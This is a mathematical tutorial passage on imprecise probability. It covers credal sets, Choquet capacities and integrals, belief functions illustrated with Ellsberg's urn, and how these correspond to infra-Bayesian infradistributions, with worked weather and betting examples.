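# Choquet capacities, belief functions and Choquet integrals as special credal sets, and their place among infradistributions

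## Credal sets, capacities and infradistributions: the definitions

Ordinary probability theory describes an uncertain situation with a single probability distribution, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the numbers add up to one. Imprecise probability is a family of theories that drop the requirement of a single distribution. Its central object is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes, any of which might be the right one. A capacity is a simpler object that assigns one number to each event, as a probability does, but the numbers for disjoint events need not add up to the number for their union. An infradistribution is more general than a credal set, because each distribution may also carry a scale factor and a constant that is added to expected values. Some credal sets can be described completely by a capacity, and every credal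 set is an infradistribution.

*Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) uses the example of a gambler facing ten doors to show why a single probability distribution may not be enough. Each door hides a roulette wheel with its own distribution, and the gambler does not know which wheel will be in play. Someone playing a single fair wheel is also uncertain, but can predict the long-run frequencies. Economists and philosophers often call the gambler's situation Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured. A Bayesian would assign a probability to each door and average the ten distributions into one. Someone unwilling to assign those probabilities can instead use a credal set, which contains all ten distributions without weighting them.

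### The worst expected value

Let X be a finite set of outcomes, say sun, cloud and rain. A walking-tour guide earns 4 in sun (too hot for most people), 10 under cloud and nothing in rain. These earnings are a payoff f, a function from outcomes to numbers. One forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for tomorrow, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The guide has no reason to trust one forecaster more than the other.

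Under the first forecast the expected earnings are 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, and under the second they are 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.8. A cautious guide values the day at the smaller number. In general, if C is a credal set and P(f) stands for the expected value of f under the distribution P, the lower expectation of f is

h(f) = the minimum of P(f) over all P in C.

The average earnings will be at least h(f) whichever distribution in C is the true one. There are other rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, such as minimising the largest regret, but only the lower expectation comes with this guarantee.

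"Convex" means that C contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains their limits. Neither condition changes the guide's minimum expected earnings. A half-and-half mixture of the two forecasts, for example, gives expected earnings of 4.9, midway between the two values, so adding mixtures to the set never lowers the minimum. The guide's credal set is therefore the line segment between the two forecasts, and h(f) can be found by checking only the two ends. For a credal set with thousands of corners, finding h(f) usually means solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) for each new payoff.

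Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the standard treatise, calls a payoff f a gamble and h(f) its lower prevision, which he reads as the highest price at which a person would buy f. He calls such prices coherent if they meet three conditions. The price of f is at least the lowest amount f can pay, multiplying f by a non-negative number multiplies its price by the same number, and the price of f + g is at least the sum of the prices of f and g. His lower envelope theorem shows that coherent prices are always the lower expectations of some credal set, so pricing gambles coherently is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected payoff over a set of distributions.

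### One number per event

An event A is a set of outcomes, and its indicator function equals 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The lower probability v(A) is the lower expectation of that indicator. The numbers for the guide are as follows.

| Event | First forecast | Second forecast | Lower probability v |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cloud | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| rain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
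| sun or cloud | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| sun or rain | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| cloud or rain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The lower probabilities of the three single outcomes add up to 0.7 rather than 1 because the forecasters disagree. Each event also has an upper probability, the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. This equals 1 minus the lower probability of the complement, so for rain it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

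The function v in the last column is a capacity, which means that v(∅) = 0, v(X) = 1, and v(A) ≤ v(B) whenever A is contained in B. Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in 1953, in *Theory of capacities*, with potential theory in mind. Statisticians later used them too, and they also appear in the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer built in the 1960s and 1970s. Cuzzolin's timeline traces the name "credal set" to Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980).

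A capacity v defines a credal set called its core, which consists of all distributions P with P(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. The guide's core allows sun any probability from 0.2 to 0.5, cloud from 0.3 to 0.4 and rain from 0.2 to 0.4, as long as the three add up to 1. It therefore contains the distribution 0.3, 0.3, 0.4. This is neither forecaster's distribution nor a mixture of the two, because only the second forecast itself makes rain as likely as 0.4. Computing v from the guide's credal set and then taking the core therefore gives a larger set than the original. Cuzzolin notes, following Walley, that bounds on the probabilities of events cannot describe every credal set.

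Some capacities make poor sense as bounds on probabilities. Suppose there are three outcomes, and v gives each outcome 0 and each pair 0.7. Then v never falls when an event grows, and it is even super-additive, meaning that the value of a union of two disjoint events is at least the sum of their values. Yet no distribution satisfies these bounds, so the core of v is empty. Each outcome belongs to two of the three pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs add up to exactly 2, but their lower bounds add up to 2.1.

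A subtler fault is slack, where a capacity gives an event a lower value than its own constraints imply. Let v give 0.9 to "sun or cloud", 0.9 to "sun or rain", and 0 to every other event except the whole of X. The core is nonempty, and every probability distribution in it gives rain and cloud at most 0.1 each, so it gives sun at least 0.8. But v gives sun 0.

One condition rules out both faults. A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events A and B,

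v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

For a single probability distribution the two sides are equal. In the slack example, with A as "sun or cloud" and B as "sun or rain", the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1.8, so the inequality fails. It holds only if the value of sun is raised to at least 0.8, which is the lower bound already found from the distributions. Destercke and Dubois (2014) state in *Special Cases*, a survey of simple models of imprecise probability, that every 2-monotone capacity has a non-empty core and that each v(A) is the smallest probability of A in that core. The converse fails, since some credal sets have lower probabilities that are not 2-monotone. The upper probability of a 2-monotone capacity satisfies the reversed inequality and is called 2-alternating.

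There is a ladder of stronger conditions. A capacity is 3-monotone if any three events satisfy

v(A∪B∪C) ≥ v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(A∩B) − v(A∩C) − v(B∩C) + v(A∩B∩C).

This is the inclusion–exclusion formula of elementary probability with "equals" weakened to "at least". For k events, the right side adds the values of the single events, subtracts those of the pairwise intersections, adds those of the triple intersections, and so on with alternating signs. A capacity that satisfies the inequality for every choice of k events is k-monotone, and it is then monotone of every lower order down to 2. The guide's numbers satisfy it at order 3, with equality when the three events are the three pairs of outcomes. The left side is then 1, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 1. A capacity that is monotone of every order is a belief function, and on a finite set it comes from non-negative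 weights, or masses, on sets of outcomes.

A general 2-monotone capacity on n outcomes assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ events, so twenty outcomes require about a million numbers. Practitioners therefore use narrower families. One such family gives only a lower and an upper probability bound for each single outcome, which takes forty numbers for twenty outcomes. Destercke and Dubois report that such bounds, once mutually consistent, always yield a 2-monotone capacity.

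### Integrating level by level

An expected value with respect to a probability distribution is a weighted sum over outcomes. This formula doesn't work in general for a capacity v, because the weights of the single outcomes need not add up to 1. The Choquet integral instead sums over payoff levels. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is the area under the curve t ↦ v(f ≥ t), where "f ≥ t" is the event that the payoff is at least t.

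The guide's payoff is 4 in sun, 10 under cloud and 0 in rain. For every level t above 0 and up to 4, the payoff reaches t in sun and under cloud. The lower probability of "sun or cloud" is 0.6, so this slice, which is 4 units high, contributes 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. For t above 4 and up to 10, the payoff reaches t only under cloud. The lower probability of cloud is 0.3, so this slice, which is 6 units high, contributes 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The payoff never exceeds 10, so the Choquet integral is 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2.

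If v is an ordinary probability distribution, the same slicing gives the ordinary expected value. The second forecast gives 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.8, as before. For payoffs with negative values, one adds a constant large enough to make them non-negative, integrates, and subtracts the constant. Computing the integral requires sorting the outcomes by payoff and looking up one capacity value per slice, so an integral over twenty outcomes uses at most twenty of the million capacity values.

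The Choquet integral, 4.2, is lower than the guide's lower expectation of 4.8. It uses the 0.6 for "sun or cloud" from the second forecast and the 0.3 for "cloud" from the first, and no distribution on the line between the forecasts has both values. The distribution 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 has both, lies in the core, and gives the payoff an expected value of 4.2. So the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value over the core, as it is for every 2-monotone capacity, and the guide's credal set is smaller than the core.

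### Hypotheses that describe the world in part

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced infradistributions in 2020 as part of a theory they call infra-Bayesianism. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) for the "nonrealizable" setting, in which the true distribution need not be among those the learner can represent. A Bayesian learner starts from a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of its environment, and the usual guarantees assume that the true one is on the list. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that this assumption cannot hold when the environment is the whole world, because the world contains the learner and perhaps other, more complex agents.

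Their answer was to let a hypothesis describe the world only in part. In their example, the hypothesis is that every other bit in an infinite string is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution under which those bits are 0 with probability 1, with no constraint on the remaining bits. A learner can come to rely on this regularity without having any model of what produces the rest of the string.

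Sets of distributions, which Walley's theory already had, capture much of this idea. Diffractor and Vanessa found them insufficient when the agent must act on an observation. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails" in one of two possible environments. In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

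When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. It chooses what to say on heads by comparing worst-case expectations before the toss. If it plans to say "tails" on heads as well, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. If it plans to say "heads" on heads, it expects 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The better plan is therefore to say "tails" on both outcomes.

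Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions each environment on that fact and looks only at the rewards still to come. Either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its own plan. That reason came from the tails branch, which would have contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent still counts those two amounts, and leaves the probability of the heads branch at one half instead of scaling it up to 1, the totals are the same as before the toss and "tails" is again the better choice.

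An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure (non-negative weights on the outcomes, which need not add up to 1) and b is a non-negative constant. The value of a payoff f under (m, b) is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of f's values weighted by m. In the coin example, the weights in m add up to 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

### Two forms of an infradistribution

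An infradistribution can be written as a functional, a rule h that takes a payoff and returns a number. On a finite set of outcomes the rule has to meet four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if f pays at least as much as g in every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
- Concavity: h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(g) for every p between 0 and 1.
- Normalisation: h gives the constant payoff 0 the value 0 and the constant payoff 1 the value 1.
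- Lipschitz continuity: there is a fixed number L such that, if f and g differ by at most d in every outcome, h(f) and h(g) differ by at most L·d.

Infinite sets of outcomes need a further continuity condition. Concavity is the only condition in this list that is looser than its counterpart for a probability distribution. Expected value under a single distribution satisfies it with equality, whereas here an inequality is enough. With the inequality, a blend of two payoffs can be worth more than the average of their separate values, because blending hedges.

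The second form is a set H of a-measures. H is closed and convex, the total weights of its measures have an upper bound, and whenever it contains (m, b) it also contains every (m, b′) with b′ larger than b. Write λ for the total weight of m. Normalisation then says that some member has b = 0, that some member has λ + b = 1, and that no member has λ + b below 1. The two forms determine each other through

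h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H.

Each a-measure (m, b) gives a function m(f) + b that is affine and monotone in f, and the lower envelope of such functions is concave and monotone. Conversely, a concave function like h is the lower envelope of the planes that touch its graph from above. Because h is monotone, the slopes of these planes are non-negative, so they are the weights of a measure m. The height of each plane at the zero payoff is b, which is non-negative because h(0) = 0 and the plane lies on or above the graph. Thus H is the set of all (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. Convex analysts call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality.

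In the first version of the theory, payoffs had to lie between 0 and 1, and the set form needed measures with some negative weights. Kosoy and Appel soon allowed arbitrary bounded payoffs, and the negative weights were no longer needed.

### Types of infradistribution

Most members of H have no effect on the worst-case value, since raising b only makes an a-measure less likely to attain it. A minimal point is a member of H whose b cannot be lowered without leaving the set. Kosoy and Appel classify infradistributions by a property of h or, equivalently, by the form of their minimal points. The examples in the table use two outcomes, x and y.

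| Type | Condition on h (a ≥ 0, c any constant) | Minimal points | Example of h(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenous | h(af) = a·h(f) | b = 0 | min of 3f(x) and f(y) |
| Cohomogenous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 | min of ½f(x) + ½ and f(y) |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | λ = 1 | min of f(x) + ½ and f(y) |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 | min of ¼f(x) + ¾f(y) and ¾f(x) + ¼f(y) |
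| Sharp | h(f) = min of f over a fixed compact set K of outcomes | all distributions on K | min of f(x) and f(y) |

The weight 3 on x in the first example is not a probability. If an agent with this h has half a dollar and can bet at even odds, its best choice is to stake a quarter on y. It then has a quarter if x happens and three quarters if y does. The position's value under h is three quarters, because three times a quarter is also three quarters. The 3 is how heavily the agent weighs what happens under x. It is hard to say what fact about the world would make 3 the right weight rather than 2.

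In the cohomogenous example, the first minimal point has a measure with total mass ½. One can read the missing half as a probability of ½ that the experiment never starts, in which case the agent receives a payoff of 1. In the C-additive example, both measures have total mass 1, but one has an added bonus of ½.

An infradistribution that belongs to any two of the first three types also belongs to the fourth. The three types' conditions on minimal points are b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1. Any two of these equations imply the third, so a minimal point that satisfies two of them is a probability distribution with no added constant. A homogenous infradistribution is also crisp if all its minimal points have λ ≤ 1. Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, and since b = 0, λ must equal 1.

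A crisp infradistribution on a finite set is therefore a closed convex set of probability distributions, with the lower expectation as its h. The conditions on h match Walley's three demands on prices. Monotonicity and h(c) = c make h(f) at least the smallest value of f, scaling is part of the definition of crispness, and concavity with scaling gives h(f + g) = 2h(½f + ½g) ≥ h(f) + h(g). Kosoy and Appel acknowledged the match and named Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations as another version of the same object. Unlike the weight 3, a crisp infradistribution can be read as a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution is in the set. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the original sequence now recommends in place of itself, is restricted to credal sets for mathematical simplicity.

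A crisp infradistribution is sharp if its worst case can be any outcome in a set K, with no constraint on the probabilities of those outcomes. The lower probability of an event is then 1 if the event contains all of K and 0 otherwise. For example, the hypothesis that every other bit of a string is 0 is sharp, and K is the set of strings that obey this rule. If every other bit came from a fair coin instead, the hypothesis would still be crisp but not sharp.

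### When event numbers are enough

A capacity is attractive because it lets us compute values by sorting instead of optimisation. But in the example of the guide's weather, the line between the two forecasts and the core of its lower probability give every event the same lower probability, yet they give the same day's work values of 4.8 and 4.2 respectively. No formula that uses only the numbers v(A) can therefore be right for both. For any credal set, we have to check whether the event numbers v(A) are enough to compute h(f) for every payoff f.

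A credal set that passes this test may fail it later. Destercke and Dubois warn that further processing can turn information with a simple representation into information without one. Processing includes combining one credal set with another, as when one experiment follows another, and updating on an observation. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists the generalised Bayes rule, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule as the classical candidates for updating. We therefore also need to ask whether the new event numbers still determine the new h after the update or combination.

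## Ellsberg's urn: belief functions as mixtures of sharp infradistributions

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked his readers to choose between bets I and II below and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
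|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III. No probability distribution agrees with both choices. Under any distribution that agrees with the first choice, red is more likely than black. Adding the probability of yellow to both sides makes "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow", which favours III. The choices also break the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, by which an outcome that pays the same under two bets should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, which is nothing under I and II and $100 under III and IV, so a person who prefers I should also prefer III.

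Ellsberg's evidence was informal, and he himself wrote that controlled experiments were needed. But many of the people he asked kept their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms.

### From numbered balls to masses

Suppose the balls are numbered 1 to 90 and balls 1 to 30 are red. Each number has a chance of 1/90. We know only that each ball from 31 to 90 is black or yellow. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied the general case of a probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each point of it to a set of points in another space.

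Here the mapping Γ sends a ball's number to the set of colours the ball may have, which is {red} for the first thirty numbers and {black, yellow} for the other sixty. The mass m(A) of a set of colours A is the probability of drawing a number that Γ sends to exactly A. So m({red}) = 30/90 = 1/3, m({black, yellow}) = 60/90 = 2/3, and every other set has mass 0.

Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes two functions determined by the masses. The belief in an event A is the probability of drawing a number n for which Γ(n) lies inside A, which is the sum of the masses of all sets inside A. The plausibility of A is the probability that Γ(n) shares at least one colour with A, which is the sum of the masses of all sets that overlap A.

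| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The belief column is a capacity, so it has a core. Any distribution in the core gives red at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3. These bounds add up to 1, so both hold with equality, and the other events add no constraint. The core is therefore the set of distributions that give red 1/3, black λ and yellow 2/3 − λ, with λ between 0 and 2/3. Ellsberg described the same set as the distributions that a subject has no grounds to exclude. In general, according to Wagner, a distribution lies in the core exactly when it is the colour marginal of a joint distribution of numbers and colours that keeps the known chances of the numbers and never gives ball n a colour outside Γ(n).

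A distribution in the core gives a payoff f the expected value f(R)/3 + λf(B) + (2/3 − λ)f(Y). The worst λ puts the whole 2/3 on whichever of black and yellow pays less. Hence

h(f) = f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), f(Y)).

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, bet I is worth 1/3, bet II 0, bet III 1/3 and bet IV 2/3. These values produce the usual choices of I over II and IV over III. Adding a prize on yellow to the bet on red doesn't raise its value, because in the worst case all the non-red balls are black. Adding the same prize to the bet on black raises its value by 2/3, because the bet then wins on every non-red ball.

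This h is too cautious to describe how people bet. It values a bet on black at 0, so it would value a bet on red more highly even if the urn held one red ball and sixty others. Ellsberg reported that many people still prefer red after one red ball is removed, but eventually switch as the odds on red get worse. He proposed a compromise that scores each bet as ρ × (expected payoff under a best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff), where ρ measures confidence in the guess. For a guess of 1/3 on each colour, ρ = 1/4 and a prize worth 6, the four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4.

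Multiplying out this rule gives another belief function. With ρ = 1/4, a quarter of the mass on "black or yellow" moves to the two colours, 1/12 each, and 1/2 stays on the pair. The bet on black is then worth 6 × 1/12 = 0.5, which is Ellsberg's score. If ρ rises to 3/4 after a small sample of balls, black and yellow get 1/4 each and 1/6 stays on the pair. With ρ = 1/4 and the same guess that half of the sixty balls are black, red remains the better bet as long as at least eight red balls remain.

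### Getting the masses back from the event numbers

In the urn the masses came first, but sometimes one has only the capacity. Since v(A) is the sum of the masses of the sets inside A, we can recover the masses by subtraction. A single outcome x has mass v(x). A pair has mass v({x, y}) − v(x) − v(y), the part of its value that its members do not account for. For larger sets the subtraction removes some pieces twice, and the formula has to add them back:

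m(E) = the sum of (−1)^|E∖H| · v(H) over all subsets H of E,

where |E∖H| is the number of outcomes in E that are missing from H. Mathematicians call this Möbius inversion. For the whole urn it gives 1 − (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) + (1/3 + 0 + 0) = 0, so no mass is left for the set of all three colours.

For the walking-tour guide's lower probabilities, the formula assigns mass 0.2 to sun, 0.3 to cloud and 0.2 to rain. It assigns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to "sun or cloud", 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to "sun or rain", and 0 to the remaining sets. None of the masses is negative, so the guide's capacity is a belief function. A capacity that is not monotone of every order has at least one negative mass.

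The urn's formula for h generalises to every belief function on a finite set:

h(f) = the sum of m(A) · (minimum of f over A), over all sets A that carry mass.

To see why, consider the capacity that puts all its mass on one set A. It gives an event the value 1 if the event contains A and 0 otherwise. The event "f ≥ t" contains A exactly when t is at most the smallest payoff in A. For a non-negative payoff, the Choquet integral is the area under v(f ≥ t), so it equals that smallest payoff. Any other belief function is a weighted sum of such capacities, with the masses as weights. The Choquet integral is linear in the capacity, so it is the sum of the minima with the same weights. Since a belief function is 2-monotone, its Choquet integral is also the lower expectation over the core. The guide's payoffs of 4, 10 and 0 give 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.2, as slicing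 by payoff levels did.

Economists use this integral to describe preferences. In *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) study players who must agree on how to divide a gain whose size depends on an unknown state of the world. Each player has a belief function over the states and ranks contracts by their Choquet integrals.

### Counting minima

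The formula needs one minimum for each set that carries mass. The urn has two such sets, and one is a single colour, so we only have to compare the payoffs on black and yellow. With twenty outcomes and mass on thirty sets, computing the sum takes at most 600 payoff lookups. But in the worst case, all of the million or so subsets carry mass.

Combining simple belief functions can put mass on a very large number of sets. *Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) considers n trials that can each succeed or fail. Each trial has its own belief function, which may put mass on success, on failure and on "either". Combining these as independent sources puts mass on up to 3ⁿ sets of possible sequences. Ten trials can give 59,049 sets, and twenty can give about 3.5 billion.

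Sorting by payoff avoids listing the sets, which helps if the capacity's values are already stored or have a formula. If only the masses are known, each value must be computed as a sum over masses. A third option is to estimate h(f) by sampling, because h(f) is an ordinary average. One draws a set A with probability m(A), records the smallest payoff in A, and averages the results over many draws. For payoffs between 0 and 1, ten thousand draws give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many sets carry mass.

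### The match with infradistributions

Each minimum over a set in the formula for h is a sharp infradistribution. In infra-Bayesian theory, the mixture of h₁ and h₂ with weights p and 1 − p gives f the value p·h₁(f) + (1 − p)·h₂(f). The correspondence between belief functions and mixtures of sharp infradistributions follows directly from the two definitions.

On a finite set, belief functions are exactly the mixtures of sharp infradistributions. The masses of a belief function are non-negative and add up to 1, so by the formula for h, h is the mixture in which the sharp infradistribution on A has weight m(A). Conversely, given any mixture of sharp infradistributions, we can call the weight on each set its mass. The indicator of an event B has minimum 1 over A if A lies inside B and minimum 0 otherwise, so the mixture's value on this indicator is the total mass of the sets inside B. These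 values form a belief function with the given masses, and its lower expectation is the original mixture.

The weights are also unique, because Möbius inversion recovers them from the values on events. Three colours have seven non-empty subsets, so every belief function on them is a mixture of the seven corresponding sharp infradistributions in exactly one way. The urn's belief function gives positive weight to only two of these. Chance decides whether the ball is red, with probability 1/3, or one of the other sixty, with probability 2/3. If the ball is not red, an imaginary adversary picks whichever of the other two colours is worse for the bettor.

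Not every crisp infradistribution is a mixture of this kind. The guide's two forecasts both give at least 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 to sun, cloud and rain, which leaves 0.3 in dispute. One forecast puts all of this 0.3 on sun, and the other puts a third of it on cloud and two thirds on rain. The lower expectation over the line between the forecasts is therefore

h(f) = 0.2f(sun) + 0.3f(cloud) + 0.2f(rain) + 0.3·min(f(sun), ⅓f(cloud) + ⅔f(rain)).

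For the guide's payoffs this is 0.8 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.8, as before. The adversary here chooses between an outcome and a lottery, whereas in a sharp infradistribution it chooses only among outcomes. No rearrangement can remove the lottery, because a mixture of sharp infradistributions with the same event numbers would give 4.2.

### Infinitely many outcomes

On an infinite set of outcomes, a belief function may have no single set with positive mass, just as a continuous distribution has no single point with positive probability. The sum over sets then becomes an average over a random set. Choquet's *Theory of capacities* contains the theorem that justifies this step. Let X be a compact metric space, for example a closed interval or the space of infinite bit strings. Let Pl be a function on the closed subsets of X that meets the following conditions:

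- Pl(∅) = 0 and Pl(X) = 1, and Pl never falls when a set grows.
- Pl is alternating of every order, which means that it satisfies the inequalities for belief functions with unions and intersections exchanged and the direction reversed.
- If closed sets F₁ ⊇ F₂ ⊇ … shrink to F, then Pl(Fₙ) falls to Pl(F).

Then there is exactly one probability distribution over the non-empty closed subsets of X such that, for every closed F, Pl(F) is the probability that a random set drawn from it meets F. The lower expectation of a continuous payoff is the average of its minimum over the random set. So the correspondence still holds on compact spaces, with an integral over sharp infradistributions replacing the finite mixture.

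The continuity condition excludes some functions that are alternating of every order. For example, a finitely additive probability on [0, 1] can give every interval (0, 1/n) the value 1 and the point 0 the value 0. A random closed set that matched it would meet [0, 1/n] with probability 1 for every n. A closed set that meets all these intervals must contain 0, so the random set would contain 0 with probability 1, which contradicts the value 0 at that point.

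A weaker representation is available without any topology. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls proving in his doctoral dissertation that a mapping from a probability algebra can represent any belief function. He learned a couple of years later that André Revuz, a student of Choquet, had published the representation theorem long before. Kroupa and Hable show that the belief functions that come from random closed intervals form a simplex, as belief functions on a finite set do, and characterise its extreme points.

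### Is a belief function a set of probabilities?

So far we have interpreted belief and plausibility through the core, and this interpretation suits the urn well. The urn contains a definite number of black balls, which fixes the chance of drawing black, and the belief and plausibility of black are bounds on that chance. *On using random relations to generate upper and lower probabilities* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1977) also motivates such numbers as bounds on the probability of an event.

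Shafer gave them a different meaning in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). He kept the word "probability" for objective chances and wanted a separate calculus for degrees of belief. A mass m(A) is the portion of a person's belief that the evidence commits to A and to nothing more specific. To give the numbers a scale, Shafer imagines a coded message. Someone picks a code at random, choosing code i with probability pᵢ, and under code i the message means "the truth is in Aᵢ". A person who sees the message but doesn't know which code was used commits pᵢ of their belief to Aᵢ. The urn's masses correspond to a message that means "red" under a code with probability 1/3 and "black or yellow" under a code with probability 2/3.

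The masses can also be frequencies of incomplete observations. Cuzzolin argues that belief functions describe random variables whose observed values are sets. Suppose a camera can recognise red but cannot tell black from yellow. If we repeatedly draw balls with replacement, the camera will report "red" about a third of the time and "black or yellow" the rest. The belief in an event is the long-run share of reports that imply it, and the plausibility is the share that are consistent with it.

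Reviewers of Shafer's 1976 book wanted to treat degrees of belief as lower bounds on a set of probabilities. Shafer replied that Walley and others had built a theory that way, but that it is "a different theory, with a different scale of canonical examples". Smets thought that Shafer's later papers had confused matters by going back to random sets and to upper and lower probabilities. Smets's transferable belief model treats a belief function as a person's beliefs, with no underlying probability. Pearl (1990) reads the belief in A as the probability that the evidence proves A. Dempster later settled on three numbers for each assertion, given in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*: a probability for, a probability against and a probability of "don't know". In the urn, "the ball is black" gets 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

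The choice of meaning matters when we combine evidence. Suppose two witnesses say that a burglary was an inside job. Each is reliable with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and an unreliable witness's testimony gives no evidence. Each testimony then puts mass 0.6 on "insider" and 0.4 on "anyone". Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of the two sources and assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets. (If some intersections are empty, it discards their mass and rescales the rest.) The mass on "anyone" falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the belief in an insider rises to 0.84.

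If each testimony is instead read as a credal set in which the probability of an insider is at least 0.6, the two sets are identical, so their intersection still has a lower bound of 0.6. Infra-Bayesian theory gives the same answer because it combines two hypotheses that both hold by intersecting their sets. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The 0.84 is the probability that at least one witness is reliable, and it depends on the witnesses' errors being unrelated. The 0.6 doesn't depend on this, so a second witness who agrees with the first doesn't raise it. Cuzzolin notes that Dempster and Shafer themselves listed the question of when bodies of evidence are independent as one their theory had yet to answer.

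The reading also affects what people should bet. In the transferable belief model, a person who has to bet first divides each mass equally among the outcomes in its set. In the urn, this gives black and yellow 1/3 each, so the person is indifferent between bets I and II and between bets III and IV. The model therefore does not predict the usual choices, even though it uses the same belief function that explained them. Someone with a prior can divide the masses differently. Wagner shows that if relative probabilities inside each set stay as they were in the prior, the revised distribution is unique and divides each mass in proportion to the prior. A prior that makes black twice as likely as yellow splits the 2/3 into 4/9 for black and 2/9 for yellow.

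Cuzzolin also reports that Jacques Dubucs and Shafer distinguished two ways of connecting degrees of belief with betting. One is to offer bets at the odds that the degrees of belief define. The other is to judge that no strategy for exploiting such offers will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Dubucs and Shafer argue that ordinary probabilities support both interpretations, but that only the second applies to belief functions and justifies Dempster's rule. The dispute also affects conditioning, where Dempster's rule and the credal interpretation can give different results for the same evidence.

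Non-negative masses are not enough to decide which reading is right. The guide's masses include 0.1 on "sun or cloud", but neither forecaster reported such a mass; it is just 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3. The forecasters' reports therefore don't justify treating it as evidence and combining it with other evidence by Dempster's rule. The guide can still use the masses to compute a worst case over the core.

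## Three outcomes, none more probable than one half: 2-monotone capacities and the sorting method

A fairground wheel has three sectors, a, b and c. A player knows only that no sector covers more than half of the wheel. The credal set therefore contains every distribution that gives each outcome a probability of at most ½. If we draw the distributions on three outcomes as a triangle, with certainty of a, b and c at its corners, this credal set is a smaller, upside-down triangle inside it. Its corners are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), the midpoints of the large triangle's sides.

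Any one sector may have size zero, so each single outcome has lower probability 0. Each sector covers at most half of the wheel, so the other two together cover at least half, and each pair has lower probability ½. Requiring at least ½ for every pair is the same as allowing at most ½ for every outcome, so the core of v is the credal set itself.

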